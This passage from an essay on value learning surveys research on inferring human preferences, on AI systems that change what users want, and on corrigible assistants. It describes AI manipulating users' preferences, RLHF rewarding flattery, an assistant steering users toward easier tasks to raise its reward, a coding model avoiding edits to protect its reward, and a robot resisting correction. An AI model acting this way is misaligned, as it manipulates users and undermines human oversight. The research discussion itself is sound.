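Asking the smoker doesn't help, because "I want to quit" is more behaviour that each split into planner and reward function has to account for. Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

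The last three rows are absurd, and scientists usually get rid of absurd theories by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any split that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But the absurd splits are hardly more complicated than that, so a preference for simplicity favours them. The fourth row, for example, needs only a program that predicts the smoker's actions, plus a line that awards 1 for the predicted action and 0 for anything else.

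Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a sensible split from its reverse. Suppose the second row is reversed, so that the smoker wants to stay addicted and has a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. A machine that adopted this version would try to keep the smoker addicted.

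Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible split is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one that expresses the sensible split in a single letter. Even if one of these gaps meant that the sensible split was among the simplest, its mirror image would be about as simple, so simplicity still wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

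Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that a calm statement about smoking reveals more about someone's values than a purchase made during a craving. That assumption favors the second row.

RLHF avoids the absurd rows by assuming that people's mistakes are random. Under that assumption, the several thousand packets the smoker has bought would imply that the smoker loves cigarettes.

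Looking inside a person's head might help us work out what she wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a strong hand stays in against a confident opponent. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter the opponent by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has a better hand. If she were a program, we could check whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour. But we would have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" represents what its name suggests, and brains don't have named variables.

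### Learning the biases as well

If nobody knows how people's planning goes wrong, perhaps a machine can learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some planned ideally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by a small reward nearby. Each type also had a version that made random slips, which gave twelve types in all.

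The researchers used a neural network to model the planner. In one method, they trained it on 7,000 demonstrations labeled with their goals, then used it to infer the goals behind 1,000 others. In another, they gave it no goals but started it as a nearly ideal planner, then adjusted the model and the inferred goals together. The score is the reward a machine could get by acting on the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum.

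| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Assume that people plan ideally | 67.0% |
| Assume ideal planning with random slips | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and goals together, from a nearly ideal start | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and goals together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the simulated person planned ideally, this version learned almost nothing about what they wanted, but it predicted their moves in new grids better than the version with the nearly ideal start (72.4% against 63.6%). A developer who compared the two versions only on their predictions would have picked the wrong one.

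Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic because a neural network only roughly approximates a planner. For an ideal person, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned planners about 87%, and they conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their own figures make that conclusion seem too pessimistic. Across all twelve types of simulated person, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it did very badly with some of those who made random slips. The more serious limits are that no real people took part and that each simulated person had the same bias in every task.

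Biases can even help a learner infer preferences, if it knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a dangerous hole near two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the learner can't tell their preference from their route. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

Learning people's biases works to some extent, but both successful methods in the table depend on a normative assumption. Either somebody has to say what people wanted in the first 7,000 tasks, or the designer has to assume that people are mostly good at getting what they want. Hardly anyone would object to either when the task is walking to a reward, but people disagree about the assumption that decides whether the smoker is making a mistake by buying cigarettes.

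### Letting people say how to interpret them

The smoker seems well placed to settle which of their desires should count. Someone can want a cigarette and also want not to want it, and philosophers call that second desire a higher-order preference. Steiner builds a value learner around such preferences in *New year, new research agenda post*. In his example, the smoker predictably wants cigarettes but wants anyone who models them to treat this as an addiction rather than a "true" preference.

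His sketch assumes unlimited computing power. The machine first produces a huge number of models of the world, from crude to elaborate, each with a claim about what a person values. One might contain the concepts "dancing", "eating" and "taking the bus", and represent Steiner as liking dancing. The machine then uses initial rules to score the models, for example by how well they predict and how simple they are. People also label some events as good, and models that agree with the labels gain points. Finally, the machine uses further rules to combine the best models and rate possible plans.

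Then the machine searches what it has inferred for any preferences about how the modelling should be done. If the smoker wants cravings treated as an addiction, the machine adjusts the rules slightly in that direction and runs the whole process again.

Steiner can't yet fill in many of the steps, which he calls "miracles". Nobody knows which starting rules would favour models that contain people with goals over models that are just accurate programs, which apparent preferences the rules should initially treat as biases, or exactly how a wish about modelling should change a number in the algorithm. It is also unclear how a machine should apply such wishes when its own actions can alter its hardware.

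Another gap is that people value things like friendship and dignity, while a machine's most accurate model of the world may be built from quite different concepts. If it represents the smoker as a mass of chemical reactions, it needs a way to identify which reactions amount to "addiction" and to extend the word to cases where the chemistry is new. This looks less hopeless than it did in 2022, because current language models already use such concepts about as people do, and a designer could start from their concepts. But a model's ability to explain both "craving" and "wish" doesn't determine which should take priority.

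The repeated adjustments can also settle in opposite places depending on the starting rules. If those rules give most weight to what people say, the machine will give weight to the smoker's wish to quit, give words even more weight in the next round, and end up ignoring the purchases. If the rules give most weight to actions, the machine may discount the same wish as talk and end up ignoring what the smoker says. Steiner accepts that there is no essence of value for the machine to discover and that somebody has to choose how to model people. Higher-order preferences let people take part in that choice, but somebody still has to choose the starting rules without them.

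### When the AI changes what people want

An assistant that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants, a possibility the smoker example left out. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about health instead of nagging her about vegetables. Alice would then eat badly and feel content, which would have horrified her at the start.

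To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. Their simplest example is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him. After that he likes them, and each is worth 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three videos add up to

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

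A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that follows his original preferences would leave him alone, which seems right. But the same rule works badly for Derek, a character borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

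Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | People can't outgrow them, and Derek is miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still push Derek into poetry |
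| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | In most of the examples, the AI may only do nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| One version that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| Every version the person might become, each of which must find the AI's conduct at least as good as inaction | Often nothing except inaction qualifies |

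Ordinary RLHF is closest to the second row, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. This is why RLHF rewards flattery and false confidence.

These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They are still hard to dismiss because the AI in them already knows every preference Bob could have and what would produce it, so asking more questions wouldn't help. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers can stay the same if we replace the conspiracy videos with piano lessons, which Bob dreads at first and later loves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a system judged only by how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences may be respecting them or shaping what they want.

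People could also evaluate changes in their preferences, a promising addition that Carroll and colleagues leave for later work. Bob could say that he would be glad to come to love the piano but wouldn't want to be talked into a conspiracy theory. Alice's first request was already such a preference. Asking people for these preferences helps with changes they can foresee, but they often can't judge a new way of life before living it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends through such changes without a theory of whose preferences count.

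### Are preferences the right target?

Friends may manage because they aren't trying to maximise anybody's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers shouldn't try to either. It uses "preferentist" for the view that values are preferences, that rational agents maximise how well their preferences are satisfied, and that AI should do this on people's behalf. This view is often unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a proxy.

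Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences come from reasons and values, which a score leaves out. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains the loss using philosophers' distinction between thin words such as "bad", which only condemn an action, and thick words such as "cruel", which also describe it. A stored comparison is like a thin word because it records only that one reply was worse.

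Scores also can't represent a person's inability to rank two options, because one score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law. If they valued the two equally, an extra $1,000 from the law firm would make them prefer law, but usually it doesn't. An assistant that has learned such scores will steer the person towards whichever career scored higher.

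Their alternative is to align each system with the standards for its role, as we expect a nurse to meet the standards of nursing and not just to please patients. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which knows that it may be wrong about what a person wants and doesn't assume without good reason that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets people's values grow without manipulating them. It also respects others, so it might talk an angry user out of revenge and refuse to help with it.

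Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do much of this but mislabel it. Raters who judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless apply a standard, and their comparisons are evidence of what that standard requires. An assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but how it should use that knowledge is a separate question.

There is an old theoretical argument on the other side, from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and so do the AI's. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the AI does too. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the AI must then be maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where a utility is a number for how much someone prefers an outcome:

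U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The unanimity requirement is very hard to reject, but the axioms are easier to doubt because they rule out people who can't rank music against law. Even if we accept the axioms, the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, offers a more practical defence. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether reformers need a picture of a perfectly just society or can simply fix the injustices they see. Pattison places RLHF in the second camp. Raters say which of two replies is less harmful, developers patch the failures they discover, and nobody has to define the good first. Pursuing an ideal can also backfire. Race would make no difference to hiring in a perfectly just world, but a hiring program that ignores race today can still discriminate through postcodes and names, and this is harder to detect without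 data on race. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Pattison concludes that preference-based alignment has "a robust normative foundation".

This shows that developers can make progress without a theory of the good. But that progress depends on people noticing the harms. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits Pattison's account quite well, since users saw the flattery within days and OpenAI withdrew it. A chatbot that made its users slightly more dependent on it each year would be much harder to catch by comparing replies, and its users might prefer it the whole time.

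The best argument for preferences is probably that they give standards their authority. Someone has to set role standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. Bridgers, who worked on the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, argues that an AI's action is by definition not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. On this view, a standard that people would reject after careful thought has no authority over them, even if those who wrote it think it wise.

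Both sides therefore need people's judgements, which makes them closer than they first appear. They disagree about what a chatbot should do for someone who understands exactly what flattery does and still wants to be flattered. The chatbot should oblige if the target is that person's preferences, but it may have reason not to if the target is being a good assistant. Role standards seem the better guide to what a developer should ask raters, since a question about a particular standard is clearer than "Which is better?", but the developer still has to ask. Li adds that negotiating these standards may favour communities that already have the means to organise and speak for themselves.

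### Cases that nobody has judged yet

People can only judge what they can picture, and a powerful AI may bring about situations that nobody has pictured. For most of history, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing as well, so nobody needed to say which of the two was death. Ventilators could keep a person breathing after their brain had stopped working, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide. Even unlimited answers from people in 1850 about who was dead would have fitted both definitions equally well.

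This problem also arises routinely, on a smaller scale, with reward models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the training data for these models cover narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows instructions, rather than what is good for a person across a whole life. There is little reason to expect scores learned in one setting to hold in a very different one.

If a developer described unfamiliar cases and asked people to judge them, people would often form a view on the spot, and their answers would be sensitive to wording. A machine that copied those judgements would also have the same limits. Steiner gives the example of a system that learns to evaluate plans as people do and so fails to endorse the steps that would lead to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't recognise them as good.

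He would prefer a machine that works out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this idea coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, and it at least aims at the right kind of answer. But someone who learns the same facts in a different order, or from different friends, might reach different conclusions. The designer has to choose which hypothetical way of becoming wiser counts, and people's present answers may conflict on that too.

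### Could instructions and corrections be enough?

Much of this matters less if nobody builds a machine that acts on a complete theory of human values. Developers could instead build systems that follow instructions, stop when told to, and let people repair their mistakes. Such a system doesn't have to find the smoker's true self, because it only follows instructions about whether to order cigarettes. When something like the ventilator comes along, people decide what the system should do and tell it. Steiner counts "try to put humans in control" among the tenable plans, and would favour it if very powerful AI were about to arrive.

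It may also be safer than value learning. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from people who pursue those preferences badly. A robot that infers the smoker is an addict has a reason to block the way to the shop and to resist anyone who tells it to move. If it has inferred the opposite of what the smoker prefers, that resistance could be disastrous. Steiner concedes that his approach would mean giving up control earlier.

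Plenty of software already works this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to theorem provers and route planners, which take a task, compute for a limited time and stop. These programs don't represent their own off switch, so they don't act to protect it. A general assistant that stays on between tasks and understands its user is harder to limit in this way. If its training rewards total success over ten tasks, it may do better by changing what the user asks for. For example, it might succeed at 60% of the hard tasks its user sets but 95% of easy ones. Ten hard tasks would earn 6 points on average. If it spent the first turn talking the user into easier requests, the other nine would earn about 8.6. Cursor's Composer did something milder when it learned to ask questions instead of making edits that might lower its reward.

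Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants designed to lack some preferences. Such an assistant would rank the possible results of a given series of instructions, but would not rank one series against another. It would try hard to do whatever it was asked and have no reason to influence what people asked for. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on machines that neither seek nor avoid being switched off. Nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

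The reply seems to succeed for systems whose mistakes people can see and undo. Such systems need only a rough, correctable picture of what people want, which current tools can supply, and they can leave the smoker's true values undefined. But the reply doesn't remove the need for elicitation, because accepting correction is only useful if people are able to give it.

An obedient assistant must not manipulate the person who instructs it, and following that rule requires some knowledge of values. Steiner points out that calling an influence manipulation means judging that a preference it produced shouldn't count. So developers would have to ask people which kinds of persuasion they accept, ideally before anyone has tried to persuade them.

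The assistant also has to know what to mention before it acts. Any plan has thousands of side effects, and the user will want to hear about a few of them. Failing to mention one of these matters most when the effect is irreversible. Steiner describes delegative reinforcement learning, in which a machine hands difficult decisions to its supervisors. Its guarantees hold only if those supervisors never make a choice that permanently harms them. Real supervisors sometimes will, so a tool should find out in advance which losses people consider irreparable, and the assistant should check with them before risking any of those.

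Instructions can also conflict. Alice's assistant can't obey both of her requests, and always following the latest one would make the first pointless. When she makes the first request, the assistant could ask her what would count as changing her mind. She might say that she has to repeat the new request a day later, when she isn't hungry. She may later regret that rule, but it will be her choice rather than the developer's.
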